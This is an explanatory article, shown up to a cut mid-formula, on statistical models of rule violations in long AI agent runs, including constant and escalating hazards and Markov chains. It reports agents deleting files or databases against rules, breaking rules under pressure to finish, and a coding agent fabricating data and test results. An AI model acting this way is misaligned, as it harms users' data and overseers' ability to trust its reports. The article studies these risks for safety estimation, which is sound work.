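# Constant or escalating risk of rule violations in long AI agent runs: models, estimation and safe run length

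## Agents, steps, violations and hazard

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to produce text, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Companies and individuals give agents jobs that take dozens or hundreds of actions, such as repairing a program, processing a queue of refunds or clearing out old files. Most of this work comes with rules, and an agent that works alone for hours has many chances to break one. How the risk grows with the length of the job depends on whether each action carries the same small risk regardless of what came before, or a first violation makes further ones more likely. This difference affects how long an agent can safely work unattended and what its operators should do after it breaks a rule.

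### The loop and the growing context

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. The loop starts with a text called the context, which contains the instructions, a description of the available tools and a record of the work so far. The model reads the context and writes an action, usually a tool call, which is a structured request such as a command to delete a file or search a mailbox. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and writes its next action.

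A step is one cycle of reading and acting. A run is one continuous attempt at a task, from the first instruction until the agent stops. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs and split each step into the agent's thought, its action and the resulting observation. The runs averaged 28 steps on software repairs, 33 on tasks in a computer terminal and 10 on the analysis of biological data, and the longest reached 200. Instructions can also lengthen a run. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested 12 open models on office work in simulated organisations. The median number of tool calls per run rose from 22 to 41 when the models were told to keep going until the task was complete and were sent back to work if they stopped early.

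The context is the agent's memory. A model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, normally stay the same throughout a run, so the agent carries information from step 50 to step 51 as text. A violation at step 50 can therefore change the agent's choice at step 51 only if the context contains some trace of it, such as the call itself, the tool's reply or reasoning that justified it. A violation can also alter the agent's surroundings, for instance by switching off a check that would have blocked the next one. That changes what the agent is able to do, and it affects the agent's choices once a tool result reports it. A reset continues the work in a fresh context with only selected information carried over, which blocks at least part of the influence that earlier violations can have through the context.

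In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited agents' past actions to test whether those actions affect later ones. The agents were small open-weight models that decided, item by item, whether to carry out requests such as deleting a file. In some runs, the agent had correctly acted on an item whose restriction no longer applied. When the researchers changed that action to a skip and left the rest of the context unchanged, the model became more likely to skip a later item that was still restricted. The same edit at an ordinary item changed the skip rate only about a fifth as much. The study measured rule violations, but the action it edited was a permitted one, so it shows that an agent's past actions can affect later ones but not whether past violations do.

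Two other studies bear on that gap. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave models a written record of harmful past actions and asked them to choose the next one. Under a neutral instruction, some leading models always chose a safe option, while others often chose another harmful action. For task errors, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models tend to repeat a call they have just seen fail. The failed call was the most likely next action on a large fraction of test items after the failure, but on none of them before it.

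Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", a decline in a model's ability to recall information accurately as the context fills up. Length alone can therefore make a model less able to recall a rule stated at the start of a run.

### What counts as a violation

A violation is an action that breaks a rule the agent was bound by. The rule may come from the user, a company document or the status a tool displays. Unfinished-Bench, by Lee and colleagues, covers seven kinds of violation, including making payments without a required approval, deleting mailboxes under a litigation hold and stopping another team's running job. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding violations in records of agent runs, also counts acting outside the scope the user authorised, and its task includes identifying the numbered step at which the violation happened.

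Under this definition, a violation counts whether the agent broke the rule by mistake or knowingly, although an operator would want to treat the two differently. In Tian and colleagues' study, agents asked for a verdict just before acting on the restricted item mostly judged it to be allowed. In Unfinished-Bench, by contrast, the agent had written down the rule before breaking it in 89% of a judged sample of violations of rules in documents.

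Some violations result from a series of steps that are each allowed. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of an insurance workflow in which any account with three or more material exceptions must go to a human. The agent is allowed to merge duplicate records, reclassify discrepancies and close flags it raised itself. After it does all three, the routing rule receives a count of one exception, so the account never goes to a human. Someone reading the log can date such a violation only to the step that completed the sequence.

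A minor deviation is a small departure from instructions or plan that breaks no rule, such as filing a document in the wrong folder. Minor deviations matter because they are more common than violations and might precede them. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) tracked tool calls that left the canonical path for a task and tested whether one such call made the next more likely. It concluded that runs drift off course gradually, not because of a single early wrong call. The study measured task outcomes, so its results don't show how often minor deviations lead to violations.

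An opportunity is a step at which the agent could break the rule. An agent that spends 300 steps reading email has had no opportunity to break a rule about deletion. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) measures violations per opportunity. Its agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone, and the paper divides the number of commands aimed at locked files by the number of attempts to move or delete any file that was there. One model, Qwen3-8B, broke the rule in 22.8% of these attempts when it acted without written reasoning and in about 2% when it reasoned first. A rate per step would have been lower, because listing files and checking their status also take steps.

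### Why a violation is not a task failure

Much of the research on long runs concerns failure at the task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) describes a task as a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, so an agent can fail at most once per run. The same limit applies in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), where an agent could at each of 20 steps either wait for a larger reward or take a smaller one and end the episode. Agents that waited to the end were censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event (taking the smaller reward) had occurred.

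An agent can break a rule and still finish its task. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space, cleared the largest directory it could find and completed its task. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark scored the run as solved. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records completion and safety separately for this reason. In its tests, agents had to resume a task whose safety rule appeared only far back in a long conversation. GPT-5.5 finished the task safely in 76.3% of runs and finished it while breaking the rule in 12.4%. In nearly all the other runs, it followed the rule but didn't finish the task. No run of this model both broke the rule and failed the task, so a test of task success alone would have passed every run that broke the rule.

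In some settings an agent can complete its task only by breaking a rule. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks in which a documented rule made the user's instruction impossible to carry out. Adding pressure to finish raised the share of runs with a violation from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. An agent that completes more of these tasks breaks more rules, so a falling task failure rate is poor evidence about violations.

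Unlike a task failure, a violation need not end the run, so an agent can go on to commit another. Failure data usually record one outcome per run, with no events after the first. Some task studies score errors step by step and can record many in a single run. Their results are closer in form to what a study of repeated violations needs, though a wrong step in a coding task is different from an unauthorised deletion.

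### Probability, independence and hazard

The conditional probability of A given B, written Pr(A | B), is the share of the cases with B in which A also occurs:

Pr(A | B) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(B)

Two events are independent if learning that one occurred leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so that Pr(A | B) = Pr(A). In the software runs reported by Rahman and colleagues, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time when the step before it was correct and 40.4% of the time when the step before it was wrong. The errors in these pooled records are therefore not independent. They are task errors, and the cause of the clustering cannot be determined from these figures alone.

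For violations, number the steps of a run 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let Vₜ equal 1 if the agent commits a violation at step t and 0 if it does not. The hazard at step t is the chance of a violation at that step, given everything that has happened in the run so far:

hₜ = Pr(Vₜ = 1 | the run before step t)

The hazard is conditional on the task, the length of the context and any earlier violations. It is zero at a step that offers no opportunity for a violation. Shen and colleagues define nearly the same quantity for each opportunity, but use it only up to the first violation. Studying repeated violations requires measuring the hazard after the first violation too.

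### The chance of any violation, the number and the harm

Let N = V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ be the number of violations in a run of n steps. The chance of any violation, Pr(N ≥ 1), is the figure to use when even one breach is intolerable, as with the release of medical records. The expected number of violations, E[N], is the average count over many runs of the same kind. This average does not determine the chance of any violation. For example, ten violations in a hundred runs could be one violation in each of ten runs, or all ten in a single run. The average is 0.1 violations per run in both cases, but the share of runs with any violation is 10% in the first and 1% in the second.

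Violations differ in how much harm they do. Deleting the only copy of a ledger without approval may do far more harm than deleting a duplicate. Shen and colleagues count a forbidden call as unsafe even when the tool returns an error, so a violation can be harmless. Rahman and colleagues flagged 65 unsafe actions in an audit of their runs and judged 75% of them irreversible. Harm also does not simply add up across violations. An agent that deletes a file and later its backup does more damage than two deletions of separate files in separate runs would.

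### Four accounts of how violations arise

Under constant hazard, the chance of a violation is the same at every step, regardless of what happened before. Under state dependence, an earlier violation itself changes the chance of a later one, and escalation means that it raises that chance. Context drift is a change in hazard caused by the length or content of the context, and it can happen without an earlier violation. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes one way it could arise, in which the safety constraint sits near the start of the conversation while tens of thousands of tokens, the units of text a model processes, accumulate after it. Heterogeneity means that hazard differs between tasks, models or settings. A violation is then evidence that the run was risky from the start, and pooled logs will show violations clustering even when each run's hazard is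 constant.

These accounts can be true together and are easy to confuse. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of more than 3,100 runs that mainly concerns task failure, reports that early deviations carry through into later actions and that agents retain constraints less well as their context fills. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that agents rarely defied a rule immediately, and did so only as evidence built up that they could not finish the task while following it. In such a run, the risk would rise without an earlier violation to trigger it. Models also differ widely. On the same Unfinished-Bench tasks, with rules in documents and pressure to finish, one model broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and another in 89.7%.

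This problem has already come up in research on task failure. Ord first proposed a constant hazard and later concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replied that the curves Ord relied on cannot support this conclusion, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce the same curves.

### A running example

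The calculations use an invented example. An office agent is tidying a company's shared files and must get a manager's approval before deleting anything. The job takes 400 steps, and for simplicity each counts as an opportunity to delete something without approval. The agent completes all 400 steps even if it breaks the rule, and nobody intervenes or resets its context.

In the constant version, the hazard is 0.002 at every step. In the escalating version, it starts at 0.002, rises to 0.05 on the step after the first violation, and stays there for the rest of the run, regardless of further violations. Neither number was measured, but the situation is realistic enough. Shen and colleagues illustrate their study with an agent that must ask before deleting email and that, after a long stretch of unrelated conversation, starts deleting without asking. The 25-fold jump in the escalating version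 is steeper than the 11- to 14-fold jump that Rahman and colleagues found for task errors.

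## What a constant risk per step predicts

Suppose that at every step the office agent has the same chance p of deleting something without approval, whatever it did earlier in the run. It gets through any one step cleanly with probability 1 − p. Since earlier steps make no difference to later ones, these probabilities multiply, and the agent gets through n steps cleanly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one violation is what remains:

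Pr(N ≥ 1) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each step adds p to the average count, so the expected number of violations is np. The variance, which is the average squared distance between a run's count and the mean, is np(1 − p). For small p this is almost equal to np, so constant hazard predicts a variance close to the mean. With the example's hazard of 0.002, the figures are:

| Steps | Chance of any violation | Expected number | Variance | Chance of two or more |
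|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.181 | 0.20 | 0.1996 | 0.017 |
| 400 | 0.551 | 0.80 | 0.7984 | 0.191 |

In short runs, the chance of any violation is nearly the same as the expected number of violations, because few short runs have more than one. The gap between the two grows as runs lengthen. Going from 100 steps to 400 quadruples the expected number but only triples the chance of any violation, since some of the extra violations fall in runs that already had one.

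Under this model, once p is known, a run's past doesn't help predict its future. The chance of a violation in the next 100 steps is 18% for an agent that has just started, for one that has worked 300 steps without a violation, and for one that broke the rule at step 300. Splitting the 400 steps into four runs of 100 leaves the chance of at least one violation at 55%, so a limit on run length would help only by reducing the total amount of work.

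The variance shows whether violations cluster in a few runs. In the earlier example of ten violations in a hundred runs, the variance is 0.09 if they fall in ten different runs and 0.99 if all ten fall in one. A variance of 0.99 is about ten times the mean, which is very hard to reconcile with a single constant hazard.

### What the formula needs

The formula for the chance of at least one violation requires a constant hazard only until the first violation. The probability of a clean run is the product of the chances of avoiding a violation at each step, given that all earlier steps were clean. The escalating version of the office example therefore has the same 55% chance of at least one violation as the constant version, because its hazard changes only after the first. The formulas for the expected number of violations and its variance require the hazard to stay at p throughout, because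 both quantities depend on what happens after a violation.

The number n has to be the number of steps at which a violation is possible. If only 40 of the office agent's 400 steps involved a possible deletion, the chance of a violation would be 1 − 0.998⁴⁰, or about 8%.

The hazard also has to be the same in every run. Suppose half the runs have a hazard of zero and the other half 0.004. The average is still 0.002, and the expected number of violations in a 400-step run is still 0.8. But the chance of at least one violation falls from 55% to 40%, because all the violations occur in the risky runs, which average 1.6 each. Mixing runs with different hazards always lowers the chance of a violation below the figure calculated from the average hazard.

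Hazards in practice will not be exactly constant, but Shen and colleagues proved that the formula still holds as a lower bound. Suppose that on every clean history, meaning every possible record of a run with no violation so far, the hazard at the next opportunity is at least ε. Let Cₙ be the chance that a run is still clean after n opportunities. Such a run was clean after n − 1 opportunities and then avoided a violation, which happens with probability at most 1 − ε. So Cₙ ≤ (1 − ε)Cₙ₋₁, and repeating the argument back to the start of the run gives Cₙ ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ. Therefore

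Pr(N ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

The proof does not assume that steps are independent. The hazard may rise as the context grows or depend on what the agent has read, provided it never drops below ε before the first violation. For example, if the office agent's hazard never fell below 0.0005, a 400-step run would have at least an 18% chance of a violation.

No finite set of tests can establish the bound's premise that the hazard exceeds ε on every clean history. GPT-5.5 finished its task while breaking a rule in 12.4% of runs, but that figure is an average over 103 scenarios, and the hazard may have been close to zero in some of them. The bound also gives only a minimum risk, so it can show that a run is too long but never that it is short enough.

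### Why a positive hazard does not make a violation certain

If the hazard stays above some fixed ε > 0, the probability of at least one violation approaches 1 as the number of opportunities n grows. If the hazard is positive at every opportunity but shrinks fast enough, the agent still has a nonzero chance of never violating the rule.

Shen and colleagues give a counterexample in which the hazard is 1/2 at the first opportunity, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, independently of earlier outcomes. The hazards add up to 1, and the chance of never committing a violation is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.29. In their general theorem, the lower bound on the hazard can differ at each opportunity, and a violation is certain if the sum of those bounds grows without limit.

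If the office agent's hazard starts at 0.002 and falls by 1% at each step, the hazards add up to no more than 0.2, and the chance of a violation never exceeds about 18%, however long the agent works. With a constant hazard of 0.002, the chance would reach that level after 100 steps. The hazard might fall like this because a growing record of approved deletions makes the agent more likely to keep asking for approval. It can also drop to zero, for instance if someone withdraws the agent's permission to delete files. Whether very long runs are bound to fail therefore depends on the hazard late in a run, which short tests do not measure.

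### Evidence from task failure

The best-known argument for a constant hazard concerns task failure, not rule violations. The research organisation METR measured the length of tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimated each model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, because its success rate halves each time the task length increases by that amount.

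If the risk per step is constant, the 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. This prediction requires no fitting. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference from 0.322 within the noise and called the evidence only suggestive.

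The constant-risk model's fit to METR's data is weak evidence for it, because a different model fits just as well. The post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, and does not model the task as a series of steps at which the agent might fail. In the standard Bradley–Terry formula, an agent with 50% horizon h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). The 80% horizon is then exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is the ratio METR had found.

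More recent figures are further from Ord's prediction. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and its analysis implies an 80% horizon of roughly one hour, while a constant hazard predicts nearly four hours. These estimates are sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to a little over 2 hours. The ratio between them is then closer to the one-third that a constant hazard predicts, but still below it.

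Differences between tasks could produce this gap. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had offered an even chance of success, all six of six attempts would have succeeded on fewer than 2% of tasks. Such differences are the basis of Zhao's objection to the declining hazard that Ord later proposed in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

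*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measures task length directly in steps rather than in human working time. Mittal ran nine models on four families of synthetic tasks that required between 2 and 32 dependent steps, again measuring task failure. For each of the 36 combinations of model and task family, Mittal compared three shapes for the decline in success: geometric, linear, and a threshold beyond which success collapses. The geometric shape, which a constant hazard predicts, fit best in 28 of the 36.

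That result shows only that the geometric curve fit better than two rather crude alternatives. A linear decline in success implies a hazard that rises in one particular way, but Mittal did not fit a curve whose hazard could rise or fall to match the data. The results often contradict a constant hazard in one of the four families, where the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link in turn. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of attempts at 8 steps, so a constant hazard predicts 76% at 16 steps, but the actual rate was 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% at 8 steps to zero at 16, where a constant hazard predicts 45%. The samples are small (every rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts each), but these gaps are too large for chance to explain.

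Mittal also found that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concluded that the hazard rises. But this measure includes steps taken after the first error, while the geometric law for success concerns only the first error. When each answer builds on the previous one, a single mistake can make every later step wrong, so the share of correct steps would fall even if the hazard of a first error stayed constant. Both findings can therefore be true, and together they would suggest that earlier errors cause later ones.

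The paper's projections to longer tasks show how an average reliability per step can mislead. From a mean reliability of 0.61 per step, Mittal projects 42% success on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks. A single agent with that reliability would complete 8 steps only 2% of the time, since 0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02. Averaging separate curves for different models and tasks, some of them almost perfectly reliable, could produce numbers like Mittal's, but then 0.61 would not describe any particular agent.

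Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, also studied task performance, across 23,392 runs of ten open models. They expected success to fall unusually fast with length because errors are positively correlated, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. But correlation alone has the opposite effect, because for a given average error rate per step, it concentrates the errors in fewer runs and leaves more runs without any. For success to fall faster than the geometric law, the hazard must rise while the run is still error-free. Their results also show that duration can be a poor proxy for the number of opportunities for error. Between tasks that take a person under 5 minutes and tasks that take over 2 hours, a partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

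### Checking the prediction with two run lengths

A constant hazard links the results at any two run lengths, so an operator can test it without knowing p. If a share U of runs with a steps contain a violation, the share among runs with b steps should be

1 − (1 − U)^(b/a)

If the office agent's risk per step is constant and 18.1% of its 100-step runs contain a violation, then 1 − 0.819⁴, or 55%, of its 400-step runs should contain one. A higher share suggests that the hazard rises even in runs with no violation so far, as it would under context drift. A lower share suggests that the hazard falls, that runs differ in risk, or that the longer runs had fewer opportunities for violations per step. The test cannot detect escalation after a first violation, because a run with one violation and a run with ten count the same.

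*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides data for such a check, on unsafe actions rather than task errors. Agents used simulated tools for jobs such as closing a building permit, and a run counted as unsafe if the agent crossed a boundary set for the scenario, for instance by finalising a permit while an inspection was outstanding. In each turn the agent received a message and either made one tool call or gave a final answer, so a turn corresponds to a step. The researchers ran 180 scenarios with a limit of 4 turns and again with a limit of 10, keeping the model and instructions the same. The last column below applies the formula to the 4-turn results.

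| Type of risk | Scenarios | Unsafe, up to 4 turns | Unsafe, up to 10 turns | Constant-hazard prediction for 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 180 | 43.3% | 49.4% | 76% |
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% | 92% |
| Objective drift | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% | 92% |
| The 14 other types | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% | 60% |

The longer limit raised the unsafe rate, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3.5% of the time. But the increase was 6 percentage points, whereas a constant hazard predicts 32. The results imply a hazard of 13% per turn over the first four turns and only 2% per turn over the next six. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap, since even if the true 4-turn rate were 36%, near the bottom of its margin of error, the prediction for 10 turns would be 67%. The result is compatible with the prediction only for long-horizon instability,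 where agents skip consistency checks as errors build up, and that group has just 35 scenarios.

The simplest explanation is that runs ended early. The limits were maximums, and a run stopped as soon as the agent gave a final answer. If most runs were over by turn 4 or 5, raising the limit to 10 added few opportunities for a violation. At a risk of 13% per turn, less than one extra turn per run, on average, would account for the whole increase.

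Differences between runs must also contribute to the shortfall. In a separate four-turn comparison by Jia and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unsafe in 0.9% of runs, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini were unsafe in about 65%. All three were among the five models in the two-length test. If a third of the runs had the low rate and two thirds had the high one, 43% would be unsafe at 4 turns, as observed, and a constant hazard within each run would predict 62% at 10 turns. Differences between models could therefore explain around half of the shortfall. Differences between scenarios could explain more of it, since a given model may never go wrong in some scenarios, however long the run.

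The hazard might also really fall after the first few turns. Jia and colleagues examined 170 unsafe runs from their main evaluation, which had a limit of 4 turns, and found that 55% first went wrong in turn 1 or 2. They took this as a sign that many failures come early. But with a constant hazard of 13% per turn, about 57% of first violations within four turns would occur in the first two, so the timing in these runs is not evidence that the risk declines. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing when each run ended and when its first unsafe action occurred, in both short and longer runs.

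All of these rates come from runs in which another model, GPT-5.4, played a user trying to get the agent to break a rule. It adapted each message to the agent's last action, for example by urging the agent to proceed when it had paused or only checked a record. The hazard at each turn therefore depended on the simulated user's persistence as well as on the agent. An agent tidying shared files has no such opponent, so its hazard is probably far lower than 13% per step and may change differently over a run.

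## What changes when one violation makes the next more likely

After deleting a file without approval, the office agent might go back to asking, or it might treat the deletion as a precedent. Models of escalation describe the second case. They differ mainly in how long a violation's effect lasts and whether it builds up with repeated violations.

### A clean state and a violated state

In the escalating version of the office example, the agent starts in a clean state with hazard p = 0.002 and moves to a violated state with hazard q = 0.05 after its first violation. This is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current state. Here the state records only whether the agent has broken the rule yet.

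The chance of at least one violation is still 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ however large q is, because the hazard rises only after the first violation.

The expected number of violations does depend on q. The agent is still clean before step t with probability (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹, so its average hazard at that step is

p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹ + q[1 − (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹]

Adding this up over n steps gives

E[N] = qn − (q − p)[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]/p

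| Steps | Chance of any violation (both models) | Expected number, constant | Expected number, escalating | Chance of two or more, constant | Chance of two or more, escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.181 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.017 | 0.148 |
| 400 | 0.551 | 0.80 | 6.8 | 0.191 | 0.532 |

In short runs the two models are hard to tell apart, because the agent has little time left after a first violation. It spends an average of 9 steps in the violated state in a 100-step run and 124 in a 400-step run. Under escalation, quadrupling the run length therefore multiplies expected violations by about ten. The average number of violations in 400-step runs with at least one is 12.3 under escalation and 1.5 under constant hazard.

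The agent's record now helps predict future violations. The chance of a violation in the next 100 steps is 18% for an agent that has never broken the rule and over 99% for one that has.

The average violation rate per step is misleading in this model. The escalating agent commits 6.8 violations per 400 steps, or 0.017 per step. Putting that rate into the constant-hazard formula gives a violation in 99.9% of runs, but the true figure is 55%. If ε is the error rate per step, the chance of at least one error in a task of T steps is never greater than εT, the sum of the chances at each step, whatever the correlation between errors. With an error rate of 0.002 and 400 steps, correlation could therefore raise the chance of failure from 55% to 80% at most. Khanal and colleagues, who expected correlated errors to make long tasks fail faster, gave a formula in which the chance of failure grows at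 least in proportion to ε·e^(ρT) when step errors have a positive correlation ρ. This formula cannot hold in general, because exponential growth in T eventually exceeds εT.

### Returning to the lower hazard

Permanent escalation is an extreme assumption. Suppose instead that at each step in the violated state the agent commits another violation with probability 0.05, returns to the clean state with probability 0.10, and otherwise stays where it is. Returning to the clean state brings the hazard back to 0.002 but doesn't undo earlier harm, so the deleted file may still be gone.

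On average, the agent now stays in the violated state for 10 steps and commits 0.5 further violations during that time. The expected number of violations in a 400-step run falls from 6.8 to 1.2. If the chance of leaving the violated state is only 0.01 per step, the expected number is 3.3. The chance of at least one violation is 55% in all three cases.

With recovery, the violation count in a long run again grows in proportion to the run's length. The agent enters the violated state about as often as it leaves. If r is the chance per step of leaving that state, the agent spends a share p/(p + r) of its steps there, or about 2% when r is 0.10. The long-run rate is then 0.98 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.003 violations per step. This is about one and a half times the baseline rate.

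The available figures on recovery concern task errors. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a judge model examined runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two tool-use benchmarks. The agent later recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that had any. Both figures count recovery at any later point in the run, so they cannot directly replace the 0.10 in the example, which is a chance per step. If about 20 steps remained after a typical error, 18.7% would correspond to a chance of roughly 1% per step. Even after an agent corrects an error, its hazard may stay above the original level.

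*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of them, an agent, tool or other check flagged a deviation, but the response never removed its effects. The sample makes recovery look rarer than it is, because it excludes runs that recovered and went on to succeed.

The effect of one violation on the next can also be strong but brief. In the computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, a step was wrong 58.1% of the time after a wrong step and 5.3% of the time after a correct one, an elevenfold difference. If whether a step was wrong depended only on the step before, a streak of wrong steps would last 2.4 steps on average, and about 11% of all steps would be wrong, only double the rate after a correct step. Earlier steps may also matter, and differences between tasks may account for some of the elevenfold difference.

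*Modeling Event Dynamics by Self-Exciting Processes with Random Memory* (Peng, Hu and Swartz, 2026) develops a more flexible version of this model for corner kicks in football. Each corner switches play into a "hot" state for a random length of time, and another corner restarts that period. The model has no escalation if the hot state has zero length, and it has the permanent escalation of the two-state chain if the hot state outlasts the match. The time to the first corner depends only on the baseline rate, as in the office example.

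### When minor deviations come first

In the models so far, nothing raises the hazard before the first violation, so escalation cannot make that violation happen sooner. Minor deviations can raise the hazard of a serious violation before one has occurred, and so make the first one happen sooner. Suppose the office agent has a 0.01 chance of a minor deviation at each step. Its hazard of a serious violation, such as deleting the only copy of a ledger, is 0.0001 until the first deviation and 0.002 from then on. Further deviations have no additional effect.

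At the start of the run, the hazard of a serious violation is 0.0001. Among runs still free of a serious violation after 100 steps, about 61% have had a deviation, so the average hazard is 0.39 × 0.0001 + 0.61 × 0.002, or about 0.0013. Wang and colleagues call this kind of average the marginal hazard, to distinguish it from the hazard in a run with a particular history. In this example, the marginal hazard keeps rising towards 0.002.

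The chance of a serious violation within 100 steps is 7.4%, compared with 1.0% if deviations had no effect. Within 400 steps it is 45%, compared with 3.9%. Comparing two run lengths detects this kind of escalation, although it cannot detect escalation after a first violation. A constant hazard that gave 7.4% at 100 steps would give 27% at 400, not 45%. However, in a log that recorded only serious violations, this escalation would look much the same as a hazard raised by context drift.

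*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known incident from July 2025, when a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent had earlier fabricated data and test results. The fabrication was not a minor deviation, and a single case can't show that it made the deletion more likely.

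Among task errors, the first mistake in a run tends to differ in kind from later ones. Rahman and colleagues used language models to classify 6,967 mistakes from 1,122 runs, an average of about six per run. Reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while actions accounted for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. A bad plan followed by several wrong actions would produce this pattern, which a model with one hazard for all kinds of error would not capture.

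### How long until a serious violation

The minor-deviation model is an example of an absorbing Markov chain, which has at least one state that the process never leaves. Treating a serious violation as absorbing makes it possible to calculate how long the agent is likely to work before the first one, even if a real run would continue afterwards. The chances of moving between states at each step are:

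| From | To on course | To deviated | To serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On course | 0.9899 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Deviated | 0 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Serious violation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let Q be the two-by-two block of moves among the states that are not absorbing, with rows (0.9899, 0.01) and (0, 0.998). The first row of Qᵏ gives the chances that an agent starting on course is on course, or deviated, after k steps. Adding these chances over all k gives the expected number of steps in each state before absorption. The sum is the fundamental matrix:

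F = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. For this chain the first row of F is (99, 495), so the agent works for an average of 594 steps before its first serious violation. The numbers can be checked by hand. The agent leaves the on-course state with probability 0.0101 per step, which takes 99 steps on average. In 99% of cases it leaves through a deviation, and a serious violation then takes another 500 steps on average. If deviations had no effect, the average would be 10,000 steps.

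The probability that the first serious violation happens in a given state is the expected number of steps in that state multiplied by its hazard. For the on-course state this is 99 × 0.0001, or about 1%, and the deviated state accounts for the other 99%.

If the agent has a 0.05 chance per step of getting back on course after a deviation, the first row of F becomes approximately (2,063, 397), and the average time to a serious violation rises to about 2,460 steps. About a fifth of first serious violations now happen while the agent is on course, and attention to deviations would not prevent those.

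Wang and colleagues use a similar chain for task failure, with clean, contaminated and failed states and made-up numbers. An error contaminates a clean run with probability 0.03 per step, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05 per step. Raising the probability of recovery from zero to 0.25 per step increases the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. The fundamental matrix, which gives the average time spent in each state before failure, helps explain why. Without recovery, a run spends 33 steps clean and 20 contaminated. With recovery, it spends 200 clean and still 20 contaminated. The contaminated time stays the same because the probability of failing at each contaminated step is 0.05 in both cases. Recovery divides that time into shorter visits with long clean stretches between them.

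All of these calculations assume that the next step depends only on the current state. The chain therefore gives the same hazard to an agent that deviated 5 steps ago and one that deviated 300 steps ago, which may be wrong. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which applies absorbing chains to agents' success and failure at tasks, shows that this kind of error is easy to miss. It used 15 simulated datasets in which the next move depended on the previous two states. A test of whether a one-step chain reproduced the time to success did not reject the chain in any dataset, but a direct comparison with a two-step chain rejected it in all 15.

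### Violations that trigger further violations

In a self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process, every violation raises the hazard, and the effect of each one fades. In discrete steps, the hazard is

hₜ = μ + J(Vₜ₋₁ + dVₜ₋₂ + d²Vₜ₋₃ + …)

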